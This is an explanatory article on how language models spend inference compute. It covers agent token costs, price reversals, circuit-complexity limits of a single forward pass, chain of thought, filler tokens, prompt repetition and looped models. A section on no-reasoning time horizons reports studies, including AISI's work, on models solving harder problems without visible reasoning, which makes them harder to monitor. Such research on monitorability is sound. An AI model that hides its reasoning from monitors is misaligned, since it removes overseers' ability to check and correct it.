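With reasoning, the answer costs 49 times as much but takes only about twelve times as many FLOPs on Llama 3 70B. About 98% of the bill is for output, most of which the user may never see. The document costs twice as much as the reasoning but takes sixteen times as many FLOPs on Llama 3 70B and five times as many on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

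Price therefore overstates how much compute a long response takes relative to a long prompt. A 10,000-token prompt with a 1,000-token response costs $0.12, while a 1,000-token prompt with a 10,000-token response costs $0.41, even though both take the same number of FLOPs in a standard transformer. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which uses only half as many weights for each prompt token as for each response token, part of that price gap would reflect a real difference in compute.

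### Why agents read so many tokens

An agent is a model that works in a loop. It writes a short message that calls a tool, such as a command to open a file, then uses the result to choose its next step. Each turn is a new request for which the model needs the whole history. Google Cloud's live voice service works the same way, and the company warns users that it processes and bills past turns again in every new turn.

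Suppose the first prompt has A tokens and each turn adds g tokens to the history. The prompt for turn k then has A + (k − 1)g tokens, and over n turns the prompts add up to

**nA + gn(n − 1)/2 tokens.**

The second term grows with the square of the number of turns. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and adds 2,000 per turn, 500 that it writes and 1,500 that it reads from its tools. The prompt at turn 50 has 108,000 tokens, but the provider has counted 2.95 million input tokens over the 50 turns. At 100 turns the total is 10.9 million, 3.7 times as many.

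| | 50 turns | 100 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens over all turns | 2.95 million | 10.9 million |
| Output tokens | 25,000 | 50,000 |
| Price without caching | $24.60 | $89.20 |
| Price with caching | $3.22 | $8.36 |

With caching, each new piece of text costs the $10 rate once and $0.40 per million tokens each later time it appears in a prompt. For the 50-turn task, the bill is $1.08 for storing new text, $1.14 for rereading old text and $1.00 for output. Caching cuts the total by 87%, but the cost of rereading still grows with the square of the number of turns. Doubling the turns makes the cached bill 2.6 times as large.

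Caching reduces arithmetic even more than it reduces the price. With caching, the model processes each token once, as if the whole task were one long text. For a model with Llama 3 70B's dimensions, this would cut the FLOPs for the 50-turn task by a factor of about 23, while the price falls by a factor of less than eight. An agent's input token count is a very poor measure of its compute because, for most of those tokens, the server fetches stored cache entries instead of having the model process the text again.

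The saving depends on the cache lasting from one turn to the next. If the agent pauses too long, for example while it waits for a person to approve a step, the cache expires and the provider has to process the history again. Near the end of the 50-turn task, that would add about a dollar. The saving is also much smaller for short tasks. In Anthropic's example of an hour-long coding session with 50,000 input tokens, caching reduces the cost from about $0.71 to $0.53.

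### What coding agents actually spend

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured these costs by running eight models four times on each problem in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from public code repositories. The agents used about 3,500 times as many tokens as models answering single questions about code, and about 1,200 times as many as conversations about code. Input tokens accounted for most of the difference. The paper calls the growth in input tokens exponential, but it is quadratic when an agent adds a similar amount of text each turn, as in the formula above.

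They also broke down the bill for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cached tokens were the largest expense in every phase of the work, from exploring the code to testing the fix. In the one task they followed turn by turn, the cost of rereading rose steadily, while sudden increases came when the agent opened new files, ran tests or wrote long passages.

Cached tokens account for a smaller share of the bill at some other prices. In the 50-turn example, rereading would be 52% of the bill at Claude Sonnet 4.5's prices, where a cached token costs a tenth of the normal rate. It would be 21% at Claude Fable 5.2's prices, where storing a token costs 1.25 times the prompt price.

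Bai and colleagues also compared token use with difficulty, using professional developers' estimates of how long each problem would take a person to fix. Harder problems took more tokens on average, but the relationship was modest, with a Kendall rank correlation of 0.32, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. About 7% of the problems rated at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour, and about 11% of the problems rated at over an hour took fewer than the average problem rated at under 15 minutes.

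Token use also varied by model. On the same problems, Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each averaged over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5, and the gap remained on the 230 problems that every model solved. The models generally used more tokens on the 100 problems that none of them solved than on those 230. The increase was under half a million for GPT-5 but about two million for Kimi K2. Bai and colleagues suggest that the models keep searching because they can't reliably detect when they can't solve a problem.

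When the same model attempted the same problem four times, the most expensive run used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest on average, and 30 times as many in extreme cases. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, the agents more often reopened and re-edited files they had already handled. These runs may have been long because they were going badly, so the comparison doesn't show that stopping them early would have helped.

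The agents could not predict their own token use well either. Bai and colleagues asked each agent to inspect a problem and estimate how many tokens solving it would take. The correlation between estimated and actual use was at most 0.39, and every model underestimated.

### When the cheaper model costs more

If models differ so much in how many tokens they use, the price per token is a poor guide to the final bill. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by running eight reasoning models on the same sets of tasks. It defined a model's list price as the price of a million input tokens plus the price of a million output tokens, and compared this with the actual cost of each set of tasks.

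The study's first version, from March 2026, compared all 28 pairs of eight models on nine sets of tasks in subjects such as mathematics, science and programming. In 55 of the 252 comparisons, or 21.8%, the model with the lower list price cost more to run. In May, Chen and colleagues extended the study to twelve sets, including tasks for agents, and the share rose to 32% of 336 comparisons.

For example, one competition problem asks for the probability that someone wins a lottery's grand prize, given that they have won some prize. GPT-5.2 wrote 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Flash wrote 11,749. Both were correct, and they used similar methods and gave answers of similar length. Output tokens cost $3 per million for Gemini 3 Flash and $14 per million for GPT-5.2, but using Gemini 3 Flash on this problem cost about 2.5 times as much. Over all nine sets of tasks, Gemini 3 Flash cost $643 and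 GPT-5.2 cost $527.

To check whether reasoning caused the reversals, Chen and colleagues recalculated the bills without charging for reasoning tokens. The average number of reversals fell from 6.1 to 1.8 out of 28 pairs per set of tasks. In the extended study, the number of turns also affected the bills, and some models took ten times as many turns as others on the same task.

The exact percentage depends on how one compares the models. Adding the two prices gives input and output equal weight, which matches few real workloads. The largest reversal, a factor of 28 between Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, seems to come from comparing a model that reasoned at length with one that reasoned little or not at all. Among models that all used extended reasoning, the first version gives an example with a factor of 6.2. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) also notes that Chen and colleagues ran each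 model at only one reasoning setting and analysed cost separately from quality. A model that costs more than expected from its list price may also get more answers right, and a different effort setting could change how the models rank on cost.

OpenAI used the same reasoning to defend GPT-6 Astra's higher price per token. It told developers that the model's estimated cost per task was lower than that of earlier models, and that in several evaluations it had achieved better results with far fewer output tokens.

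When Chen and colleagues also sent the same query to the same model repeatedly, the number of reasoning tokens varied by a factor of up to 9.7. The query's difficulty was the same each time, so all of this variation came from randomness in how the model generates text. Even someone who knew a problem's exact difficulty couldn't closely predict the cost of a single run.

### Energy

Energy use, like price, depends on the number of tokens, the size of the batch and how much data the chips have to move. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the electricity used by text prompts to Google's Gemini app. The median prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours, about as much as a 10-watt light bulb uses in a minute and a half. The AI chips used 58% of that, and the rest went to the servers' other processors and memory,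 idle reserve machines, and overheads such as cooling. Google did not say how many tokens the median prompt and its reply contained, and the median does not show how much energy the longest responses use.

DeepSeek's throughput figures allow a rough estimate of the energy used per token. If DeepSeek's servers drew 10.2 kilowatts, the maximum for Nvidia's own server with eight H100s, an output token took about 0.7 joules and a newly processed prompt token about 0.3. The plain answer in the table above would then take about 0.09 watt-hours, and the answer with 10,000 output tokens about 2 watt-hours, not counting cooling. Both estimates assume the 2025 hardware and a large DeepSeek model, so they show the ratio between the two answers better than the energy a current model would use.

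## Why does a hard question get no more compute per token than an easy one?

A program that tests for primes by trial division runs its loop once for 341550071728320 and more than 660,000 times for 341550071728321. A forward pass in a standard transformer has no such loop and cannot rerun a layer when one run wasn't enough.

The fixed stack of layers limits both the number of operations per token and the depth of the calculation, which is the number of steps that must happen in order because each needs the result of the one before. A longer prompt adds operations but no depth. Each layer processes all the prompt tokens in parallel, and a token can draw only on what the layer below produced for it and earlier tokens. In gpt-oss-120b, a 100,000-token prompt therefore goes through the same 36 layers as a sixteen-token one. Some experimental models repeat their layers, but standard transformers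 don't.

The only loop that can run longer is the decoding loop outside the model, in which the software runs all the model's layers again for each new token.

### LeCun's criticism

In March 2024, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, described the fixed compute per token as a basic flaw of language models. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he called their reasoning primitive because "the amount of computation that is spent per token produced is constant". The compute for an answer is then the size of the network times the number of tokens, whether the question is simple, complicated or impossible to answer. LeCun pointed out that people spend more time on harder problems.

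The premise is right, apart from the extra attention that later tokens in a long text require. But the conclusion also depends on the number of tokens staying the same, and LeCun conceded in the same passage that total compute is proportional to that number. This dependence mattered less in early 2024, when chat models wrote little beyond the answer. OpenAI released its first reasoning model six months later. LeCun had predicted that a system able to devote more resources to complex problems would not work by predicting one token after another, but reasoning models devote more resources to such problems and still work that way.

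LeCun also objected that this kind of search is inefficient, and reasoning models still have this problem. A language model explores possible answers by writing them out, so it runs the whole network for every token of every attempt, including the failed ones. LeCun's alternative would improve an abstract representation of the answer step by step and turn it into text only at the end. Such a system could take more steps on a harder problem without writing any of them down.

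### What a single pass can compute

Theorists study the limits of a fixed stack of layers by comparing it with a Boolean circuit, a network of simple gates that each compute one bit from other bits. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem for inputs of every length requires a family of circuits, one for each length n.

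TC⁰ is the class of problems that such circuit families can solve when the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n, the depth stays the same however long the input gets, and every gate is an AND, OR, NOT or majority gate. A majority gate outputs 1 when most of its inputs are 1, and each gate may take any number of inputs. These circuits can, for example, sort a list and multiply or divide long numbers.

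William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a single forward pass can compute only functions in TC⁰. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the conditions for this result, which are a fixed number of layers, a context length of at most a power of n, and internal numbers whose bit count is proportional to log n. Roughly, the proof works because attention adds up contributions from many tokens, which majority gates can do in a fixed number of steps, so a fixed number of layers gives a fixed total depth. The limit on bits is necessary because a single number with unlimited precision could store an entire text.

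Composing permutations is a task that this limit may rule out. Suppose there are five cups in a row and a list of n shuffles, each a rearrangement of the cups, and the task is to find the final order. A person would apply the shuffles one at a time, which takes n steps. A shallower method combines neighbouring pairs of shuffles in parallel, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one shuffle is left. This takes ten rounds for a thousand shuffles and twenty for a million. The number of rounds grows slowly with n, but the depth of a TC⁰ circuit cannot grow with n at all.

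The pairing method puts the problem in NC¹, the class of problems solvable by circuits with two-input gates and depth proportional to log n. David Barrington showed in the 1980s that composing shuffles of five cups is as hard as any problem in NC¹, so a TC⁰ solution would make the two classes equal. With four cups, the problem is in TC⁰. Most theorists believe that the classes differ, but no one has proved it. The claim that one pass cannot follow arbitrarily long lists of shuffles depends on the classes being different.

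Theorists can prove very little about the limits of TC⁰. In Computational Complexity's *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits* (2025), Fortnow noted that nobody could even rule out TC⁰ circuits, with a possibly unrelated circuit for each input length, for all of NEXP, the problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Fortnow thinks such circuits would be incredibly surprising, but also that neural networks have shown shallow circuits to be far more powerful than expected. In November 2026, Anthropic published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the proof provides no technique for separating the traditional classes.

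At lower precision, the limit on shuffles needs no assumption. Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that if the numbers inside the model have a fixed number of bits, a single pass stays within AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without the majority gates. Theorists have known since the 1980s that AC⁰ circuits can't tell whether a long string of 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s. Shuffles can encode this problem if each 1 swaps the first two cups and each 0 leaves every cup in place. Those two cups end up swapped exactly when the number of 1s is odd, so AC⁰ circuits can't compose shuffles either.

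### Why written tokens lift the limit

The software feeds each token the model generates back in at the first layer, so the next pass can build on the result of the last one. With 10,000 output tokens, a calculation in gpt-oss-120b can be up to 360,000 layers deep instead of 36. However, the token is the only information that passes from the last layer back to the first, and a choice among 201,088 tokens carries less than 18 bits. The KV cache holds much more information, but each layer can read only the entries for that layer.

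That is enough for the cups. There are only 120 possible orders, so the model can write the current order after each shuffle. Each pass then only has to look up one shuffle and apply it to the last order written, so n shuffles take n short steps. A model that writes out every step uses far more compute than one that answers at once, entirely because it produces more tokens.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) extended this to computation in general. A Turing machine works in small steps that each depend on only a little information. The paper proves that for any problem a Turing machine can solve in r steps, some transformer can solve it by writing a number of tokens proportional to r. Conversely, if a transformer writes r tokens on an input of length n, a Turing machine can simulate it in about r² + n² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors.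 If the number of tokens may grow as any fixed power of the input length, transformers can therefore solve exactly the problems in P, the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

Li and colleagues similarly proved that T written steps are enough for a model with fixed precision to solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. They also trained models on tasks that are hard to do in parallel, including composing permutations and squaring a number repeatedly. Writing out the steps greatly improved accuracy, especially for models with few layers. Guhao Feng and colleagues had shown in 2023 that a transformer of constant size can evaluate arithmetic expressions if it writes its working. A model with a fixed number of layers that gives the answers directly would have to grow faster than any power of the input length, assuming that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ.

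Models can continue to solve more problems as they are allowed to write more tokens. In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved that models that write slightly more than r tokens, r^(1+ε) for any ε above zero, can solve some problems that models writing about r tokens cannot, as long as r is at least the length of the input. Their proof relies on the time hierarchy theorem, Hartmanis and Stearns's 1965 result that computers can solve more problems when they have sufficiently more time.

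| Result | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|
| A single pass stays within TC⁰ (log n bits) or AC⁰ (fixed number of bits) | None |
| A single pass with a fixed number of bits can't compose shuffles of five cups at every length | None |
| A single pass with log n bits can't do so either | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| A fixed-depth model needs enormous size to evaluate arithmetic expressions directly | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| A model that writes n steps can compose n shuffles | None |
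| Some problems need more than n written tokens, but n² are enough | None |

The results about what written tokens make possible show that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. He and colleagues tested this by training small transformers, most with four layers, to compose lists of 8 to 128 permutations. The permutations came from a set of 60 rearrangements of five objects, so a random guess is right one time in 60. Models that wrote the running result after every item were right at every length, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased what they had written. Models that wrote nothing did well only on short lists, though more layers let them handle somewhat longer ones. The theory predicts chance accuracy for these models on long lists, but it must also assume that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, because proving the prediction without that assumption would settle whether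 the two classes differ.

They also erased the reasoning of open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME, and accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences of the reasoning did not lower accuracy, but shuffling its individual tokens lowered it as much as erasing the reasoning did. These models clearly relied on what they had written. The drop doesn't show that a single pass could never solve the problems, because nobody knows the best accuracy a shallow circuit could reach on them, and a model trained to reason first may be unusually bad at answering without it.

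### Must a large enough task fail?

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, draw a much stronger conclusion from the fixed operation count. They treat a language model as a procedure that takes about P²d operations on a prompt of P tokens, where d is the model's width. Their theorem is that if the prompt contains a task of size n < P that takes on the order of n³ operations or more, a language model or an agent built on one will "unavoidably hallucinate".

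One measurement illustrates the fixed count. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, was given two prompts of 17 tokens each. One asked for an explanation of renewable energy, and the other asked for a number whose square is twelve less than four times its double. The model performed 109,243,372,873 operations for each prompt. This is two operations per parameter per token, as expected for a short text, while P²d would be less than a million.

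Part of the theorem is right. If the output length is fixed, a model's total operations grow only as the square of the prompt length. Some problems need more than that, by the time hierarchy theorem, so the model must get them wrong for at least some inputs. The same reasoning can rule out particular methods. Suppose Llama 3 70B reads a table of distances between 20 cities in a 1,000-token prompt and confirms in ten tokens that a given round trip is the shortest. It has performed about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations, too few to have compared all 6 × 10¹⁶ possible round trips.

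Sikka and Sikka count every possible route, but finding the shortest one doesn't require checking them all. A method from 1962 finds it exactly by building it up from shorter routes, in roughly 400 million steps for 20 cities. A trained model probably hasn't learned to do this in one pass, but the operation count doesn't prove that it hasn't, or that its answer is wrong.

Their matrix example has a similar problem. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the usual way takes about n³ multiplications, which they treat as too many. But the prompt has to contain the matrices. With at least one token for each of the 2n² entries, P²d is at least 4n⁴d, far more than n³. Strassen also found a faster method in the 1960s, and Aaronson (2026) reports in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that OpenAI proved in November 2026 that the true exponent is 9/4.

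The strongest objection to the theorem is that a model can write longer outputs. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer can carry out an n³-step computation by writing about n³ tokens. Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning tokens help, first because a reasoning model's basic operation still has the same limited complexity, and a single step may need more. That is no obstacle when the model can divide the work into small enough steps, as a Turing machine does. Their second reason is that real token budgets are far too small for many tasks. This is often true. For n = 1,000, n³ is a billion, while OpenAI's guide describes responses with at most tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. But a developer can raise the budget, so its current size doesn't show that failure is unavoidable.

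Tools weaken this argument further. An agent can write a ten-line program that performs a billion multiplications on an ordinary processor. The model's inference compute covers only the tokens it reads and writes, so its operation count doesn't limit what the program can do. Sikka and Sikka include agents in their theorem, although they accept that combined systems can overcome some of these limits and that several models working together can do more than one alone.

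A model can also give the result of a computation that someone else did earlier. Number theorists know 341550071728321 as the smallest composite number that passes a common test for primes with each of the first seven primes as a base, and published lists include it for that reason. A model that has learned this from its training text can correctly answer "No" when asked whether the number is prime, without factoring it. Sikka and Sikka count a correct answer as a hallucination if the model did not carry out the task properly. That definition makes their conclusion easier to defend, but the conclusion can no longer be used to predict whether the answer will be right.

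For many problems, checking an answer is much faster than finding it. This contradicts their further argument that one agent generally can't check another's work on such tasks because checking takes at least as long as solving. Confirming that 10,670,053 and 32,010,157 are factors of 341,550,071,728,321 takes one multiplication, far less work than finding them. Matrix multiplication is another counterexample. In the 1970s, Freivalds showed how to check whether AB = C for n × n matrices by multiplying both sides by a random list of zeros and ones, which takes only about 3n² multiplications. A wrong product passes each check at most half the time, so the chance that it passes twenty checks is below one in a million.

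### From growing inputs to a single question

The usual proof of the time hierarchy theorem uses a technique called diagonalization to construct a problem for which every program within the time limit gets at least one input wrong. The proof gives no reason to think that people often ask such questions, which further limits the theorem's use as a guide to practice. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) warns against drawing practical conclusions from diagonal arguments without careful discussion.

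Even a problem that people care about can be hard in theory and easy on most inputs. He and colleagues distinguish tasks where every shallow circuit fails on at least one input from tasks where every shallow circuit fails on a sizeable share of them. A model might answer almost every question in the first kind of task correctly in a single pass. Similarly, Fortnow argues in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that even if P ≠ NP, existing solvers and neural networks may work well on the problems people actually have.

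Complexity classes describe what happens as inputs grow without end, so they set no limit for a single question. For example, a circuit with no depth that always outputs "No" correctly answers whether 341550071728321 is prime. The classes also don't determine the input length at which a given model will start to fail. If each layer of a 36-layer model carried out one round of the pairing method, a single pass could combine 2³⁶ shuffles, about 69 billion, which is far more than any current model can read. But the trained models in He and colleagues' experiments failed on lists of at most 128 shuffles.

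## Can a model do more work without writing more reasoning?

A model can do more computation without writing more reasoning. It does more arithmetic whenever it processes more tokens, even if the extra tokens are a row of dots. Developers can also build a model that runs its layers more than once per token. In both cases, the extra computation doesn't necessarily go to the harder questions.

### Tokens that carry no reasoning

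In 2023, Sachin Goyal and colleagues trained models to use a special pause token. They added several of these tokens after the prompt and ignored the model's predictions until it had processed the last one. With the pauses, a model with a billion parameters did better on eight of nine tasks, gaining 18 percentage points on a set of reading questions but only 1 on school mathematics problems. The pauses helped reliably only when the researchers used them in both pretraining and fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows.

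Jacob Pfau and colleagues got a similar result with dots in 2024. They trained small transformers on tasks such as deciding whether any three entries in a list add up to zero. With a row of dots before the answer, the models solved cases they couldn't solve by answering at once. However, they learned to use the dots only from training examples designed for the purpose. *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* found no improvement from such tokens in three commercial models of the time, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.

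Dots placed after a problem can help because each one attends to the problem. The model's computation for a dot can produce a partial result, such as the sum of three entries, which the model can retrieve through attention when it produces the answer. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that dots placed before the problem would not help, because tokens can't attend to later ones.

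Like any longer prompt, filler tokens let the model do more calculations in parallel but not more steps in a row.

### Filler tokens in recent models

Newer models can use filler tokens, though no training designed for this is publicly known. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, gave models mathematics problems and made them answer immediately with a number. Some prompts added a count ("1 2 3 ...") after the problem, and others repeated the problem. On 907 mostly easy competition problems, Claude Opus 4.5 got 45.2% right with a plain prompt, 51.0% with a count to 300 and 51.2% with five copies of the problem. Dots and nonsense Latin worked about as well as counting. When the model was told to expect filler tokens but got none, its accuracy was 45.8%, so the gain came from the tokens themselves.

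Greenblatt also generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations. These are the results for 600 of them.

| Model | Plain prompt | Ten copies of the problem | Count to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 59.8% | 58.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 68.3% | 31.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 33.3% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4o | 15.0% | 14.3% | 14.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.7% | 17.2% | 18.0% |

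The small changes for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 could easily be chance. Gemini 3 Pro's 21-point drop with counting is too large to be chance, and it is a reason not to assume that more tokens always help.

The benefit also levels off. On the full set of 3,000 expressions, Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 46.2% with one copy to 55.1% with two and 60.4% with ten, but was 59.9% with forty. Written reasoning helps far more. With 12,000 reasoning tokens, Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the competition problems. Greenblatt's problems involve a lot of arithmetic, and he notes that filler and repetition might help only with arithmetic.

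*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a later analysis from September 2026, found larger gains. Counting to 500 raised GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points, from 77%. It added about 4 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. But on a set of numerical questions about strategic scheming, counting to just 10 lowered accuracy by 14 points.

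### Why a second copy of the prompt helps

Repeating a prompt also changes what its tokens can attend to. Suppose a prompt lists 50 names and then asks for the 25th. The model processes the names before the question, so how it processes them can't depend on which one is asked for. If the prompt appears twice, the names in the second copy come after the question in the first copy and can attend to it. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) reports that repeating the prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy on this task from 21% to 97%.

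The researchers tested seven models on ten tasks each, without reasoning. Repetition significantly improved the results in 47 of the 70 tests and significantly worsened them in none. At their loose significance threshold of p < 0.1, chance alone would have produced only about seven significant results, some of them losses. Fourteen of the tests used two tasks that the researchers had designed to show the effect, but repetition also helped significantly in at least 33 of the other 56.

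Two details suggest that the order of the text matters more than the extra computation. Multiple-choice questions gained more from repetition when the options came before the question, so the model first read them without knowing the question. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help. The models were from 2024 and early 2025 and included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. In Greenblatt's tests, those two gained nothing from counting. They gained nothing from repetition either, perhaps because a bare arithmetic expression has no separate question to read first.

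Shaier (2024) found in *Asking Again and Again* that repeating only the question in reading tasks neither helped nor hurt. This fits the same explanation, since the passage still appeared only once.

Repeating a 1,000-token prompt that gets a ten-token answer doubles the total compute on Llama 3 70B to about 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, whether the question is easy or hard. This hardly changes the wait, because the model processes the second copy in parallel during prefill. Leviathan and colleagues measured longer waits only for Anthropic's models with very long prompts.

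When the models were asked to reason step by step, repeating the prompt helped in 5 of 28 tests, hurt in one and made no clear difference in the other 22. Reasoning often starts by restating the question, so the model may already be writing the second copy itself.

### How hard a problem can a model solve with no reasoning tokens?

The newest measurement is in the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. Both times are estimates of how hard the problems are for people.

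Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 sets of tasks, using prompts and output limits to stop them from writing out their reasoning. It measured each model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model gets right half the time. The horizon had doubled about once a year, much faster than researchers had expected, and had reached just over three minutes with GPT-5.5. The study's abstract, which the research programme MATS published in June 2026, forecast that the horizon could exceed seven minutes by 2028.

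Three months later, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* put the new model's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. That figure is very uncertain because the tasks were too easy. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 sets of tasks, and a direct fit to the short-answer tasks gave an implausible two and a half hours. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary sets of tasks that would take people 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. Leaving out the sets where its scores barely varied gave 9 minutes instead.

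How long a problem takes people is also a poor guide to how hard it is for Astra. Without reasoning tokens, Astra got 89% on GPQA Diamond but solved only 31% of the sudokus and 15% of the KenKen number puzzles. Both kinds of puzzle require many steps that depend on each other, which models handle badly in a single pass.

A small experiment by Rohan Subramani shows the effect of adding steps to a question. One question asks for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. To identify the inventor, the model has to work out the city where Albert Einstein was born, the longest river through that city, the national capital farthest down that river, and the person that capital's airport is named after. Subramani also asked shorter versions that gave the answers to the first steps.

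| Starting point in the question | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |

Subramani ran each version 20 or 50 times, and OpenAI's system reported no reasoning tokens in any run. The versions differ by only a few tokens, so they take nearly the same compute, but the model gets the harder ones wrong more often. Subramani thinks someone who knew the facts would need less than two minutes for the whole chain, far less than the 40 minutes in AISI's result.

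Better pretraining probably explains part of Astra's progress. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better after pretraining also reason better without written steps. It found the same for models with certain changes to their architecture.

### Letting some tokens use fewer layers

Filler and repetition add the same amount of computation whatever the question. The computation within a single token can vary with difficulty only if some part of the model determines when to stop.

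Alex Graves proposed a way to do this in 2016, called adaptive computation time. He used recurrent networks, an older design that processes text one item at a time. The network could repeat its calculation on an item, and after each repetition a small trained component produced a halting probability. When these probabilities added up to almost one, the network moved on to the next item. Training penalised every repetition to discourage needless ones.

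On artificial tasks such as addition and sorting, the network took more steps when the problem required them. On Wikipedia text, it took more steps at the start of words and sentences, where the next character is hard to predict. It did not take many steps on random ID numbers, which are just as hard to predict but where no amount of calculation would help.

Early exit applies the same idea to a stack of different layers. CALM, a 2022 method from Tal Schuster and colleagues at Google, measures the model's confidence in its prediction of the next token after each layer, for example by comparing the probabilities of the two most likely candidates. If the gap is large enough, the token skips the remaining layers. This made generation up to three times as fast with little loss of quality. Tokens predicted with less confidence go through more layers, but they are not always the ones that matter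 for solving a problem.

Early exit is awkward to use on a busy server. A token that stops at layer 10 has no keys and values for the layers above, but later tokens may need them. CALM fills the gap by copying the token's last list of numbers to those layers. The server also processes tokens from several users together in a batch. If one token stops early but another continues, the server still has to fetch the weights of the upper layers, so the early exit saves arithmetic but little time.

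Mixture-of-Depths, which David Raposo and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, avoids unpredictable workloads by fixing how many tokens each layer processes. In one version, a router scores all the tokens at every second layer, and only the top 12.5% go through that layer. In a 1,000-token text, 125 tokens go through it and 875 skip it. The text's difficulty can therefore affect which tokens the layer processes, but not the total computation. During decode, the later tokens don't exist yet, so a small predictor estimates whether each new token would have been in the top 12.5%.

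Raposo and colleagues' models did as well as ordinary ones trained with the same compute, and could generate text more than 50% faster. Their early analysis suggested that tokens used more layers when the next token was harder to predict.

### Looped models

A looped model runs the same layers more than once. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a 2026 model with three billion weights, passes every token through the same 22 layers twice, as the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains in an article on GPT-6 Astra. About three quarters of the model's weights are in those layers. The second pass raises the arithmetic from roughly 5.3 to 9.8 billion FLOPs per token, not counting attention, without adding any weights. It also doubles the size of the KV cache, because each pass produces its own keys and values.

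Since Nanbeige4.2-3B always makes two passes, its compute per token is as fixed as in an ordinary transformer. Other looped models can vary the number:

- The Universal Transformer, from 2018, repeats a single layer and uses Graves's halting probabilities, with a maximum number of steps. In tests with short stories, Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues found that it averaged 2.3 steps per token when a question depended on one fact from the story, 3.1 for two facts and 3.8 for three.
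- Mixture-of-Recursions, from 2025, uses a router. In one version the router decides at the start whether a token will get one, two or three passes, and in the other it chooses again before each pass which tokens continue. The decision depends on the context, so the same word can get different numbers of passes in different sentences.
- Ouro, from the Chinese company ByteDance, has 48 layers and up to four passes, with a trained gate that chooses which pass supplies the output. But the published software runs all four before choosing, so an easy token saves nothing.
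- The recurrent-depth model that Jonas Geiping and colleagues published in 2025 has two initial layers, four that it repeats and two final ones. The user can set the number of repetitions, or the model can stop when another repetition barely changes the probabilities for the next token.

The Universal Transformer gives the clearest evidence that extra steps went to harder questions, but those questions were about short, artificial stories. In the recurrent-depth model, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, levelled off after about eight steps, while school mathematics and programming problems benefited from more. But when the model chose when to stop, Geiping and colleagues found that it took fewer steps on high-school mathematics questions than on questions about moral scenarios. The model stops when its output probabilities change little from one step to the next, which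 can happen even when its answer is wrong.

Looping seems worthwhile even with a fixed number of passes. SMELT, a September 2026 study, compared looped and ordinary mixture-of-experts models with similar compute per token, total size and KV cache, and estimated that the looped models needed about 7 to 18% less training compute to predict text equally well. A 2025 study found that looping improved multi-step mathematics but barely changed how much information a model could memorise, which makes sense because looping adds calculation but no weights. In the Mixture-of-Recursions tests, the ordinary transformer was best at the smallest scale, but the looped models caught up or did better at larger ones.

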